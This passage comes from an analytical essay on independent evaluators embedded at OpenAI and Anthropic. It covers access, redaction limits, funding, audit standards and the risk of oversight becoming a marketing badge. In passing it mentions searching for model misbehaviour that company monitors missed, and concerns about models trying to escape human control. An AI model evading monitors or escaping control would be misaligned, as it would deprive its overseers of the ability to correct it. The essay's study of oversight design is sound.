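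OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the non-profit's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

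The narrower projects at OpenAI may still be well aimed. Transluce will examine the tests themselves, which is close to measuring a detection rate, with access to many old transcripts and at least one unreleased model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run. Few companies have asked outsiders to look specifically for what their own checks missed.

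The limits on publication could hide the most important results. Transluce cannot publish findings about internal-only models, where Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the unredacted report. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

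Anthropic's redactions have already weakened one report, the assessment of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the conclusions themselves.

Evaluators' funding also varies. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant number of free tokens from them. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, and OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators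 should have no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

#### Lessons from other audit systems

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and identified five things their designers must settle: what the auditor examines, who chooses and pays the auditor, what access and legal protection the auditor gets, what professional standards apply, and what must happen after the audit. The new arrangements deal best with access. They are weak on the choice of auditor, since each company picked its own evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff.

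They do even less to ensure that a company acts on the findings. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but its published terms give it no power to delay a release. Raji and colleagues warn that an audited company may ignore the results. If an evaluator finds something serious, public pressure may be needed to make the company act, as it was in many of the successful audits that Birhane and colleagues reviewed.

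Common standards would help outsiders judge the evaluators. Nearly all the audit systems Raji and colleagues surveyed had specific rules about what an audit covers. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks much of the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" frontier companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, would rather see the evidence published than have the public rely on experts' private judgement. If she is right, a rule that locks in today's methods could do harm by giving companies an easy test to pass.

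### Costs and the danger of another badge

Some of these measures are harder to carry out than others. A company can plant faults with its own staff, and publishing a detection rate adds only a sentence to a report. Deep reviews take skilled people away from other work and may delay a release while competitors go ahead. Embedded evaluators need computers, supervision and time with busy engineers, and each additional person who sees a company's secrets adds some risk of a leak. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told a conference in October that testing a complete agent, including the software around the model, is still expensive. Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including funding, by December 15.

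Capable evaluators are also scarce. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if it overlooks a kind of problem, both companies may overlook it too. Funding a second group with different methods might uncover more than expanding METR, because evaluators with similar methods tend to miss the same problems.

One objection to outside review is that companies could use it as a badge to reassure people, as some already have. HireVue used ORCAA's conclusion in its marketing, and Raji and colleagues describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI used a civil liberties group's method to claim it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups." Its accuracy had no bearing on the legal challenges over how it had collected images of people's faces.

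Gyges (2026) applies this objection to METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR had also earlier denied, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, ever claiming to audit anyone or provide meaningful oversight.

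Gyges is right about authority, and comparing METR to bank examiners overstates what it can do. His claim that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight is less convincing. A company that wanted only the appearance of oversight would probably not give up its veto or let the evaluator complain publicly about redactions. METR has also published unwelcome conclusions about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and its request for transcripts led Anthropic to find the fourth break-in.

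METR's involvement would do harm if it led Anthropic's own staff to search less, or if customers took it as proof of safety. Anthropic could check whether its staff search less by planting faults in its internal tests before and after outside teams arrive, and comparing how many its employees find.
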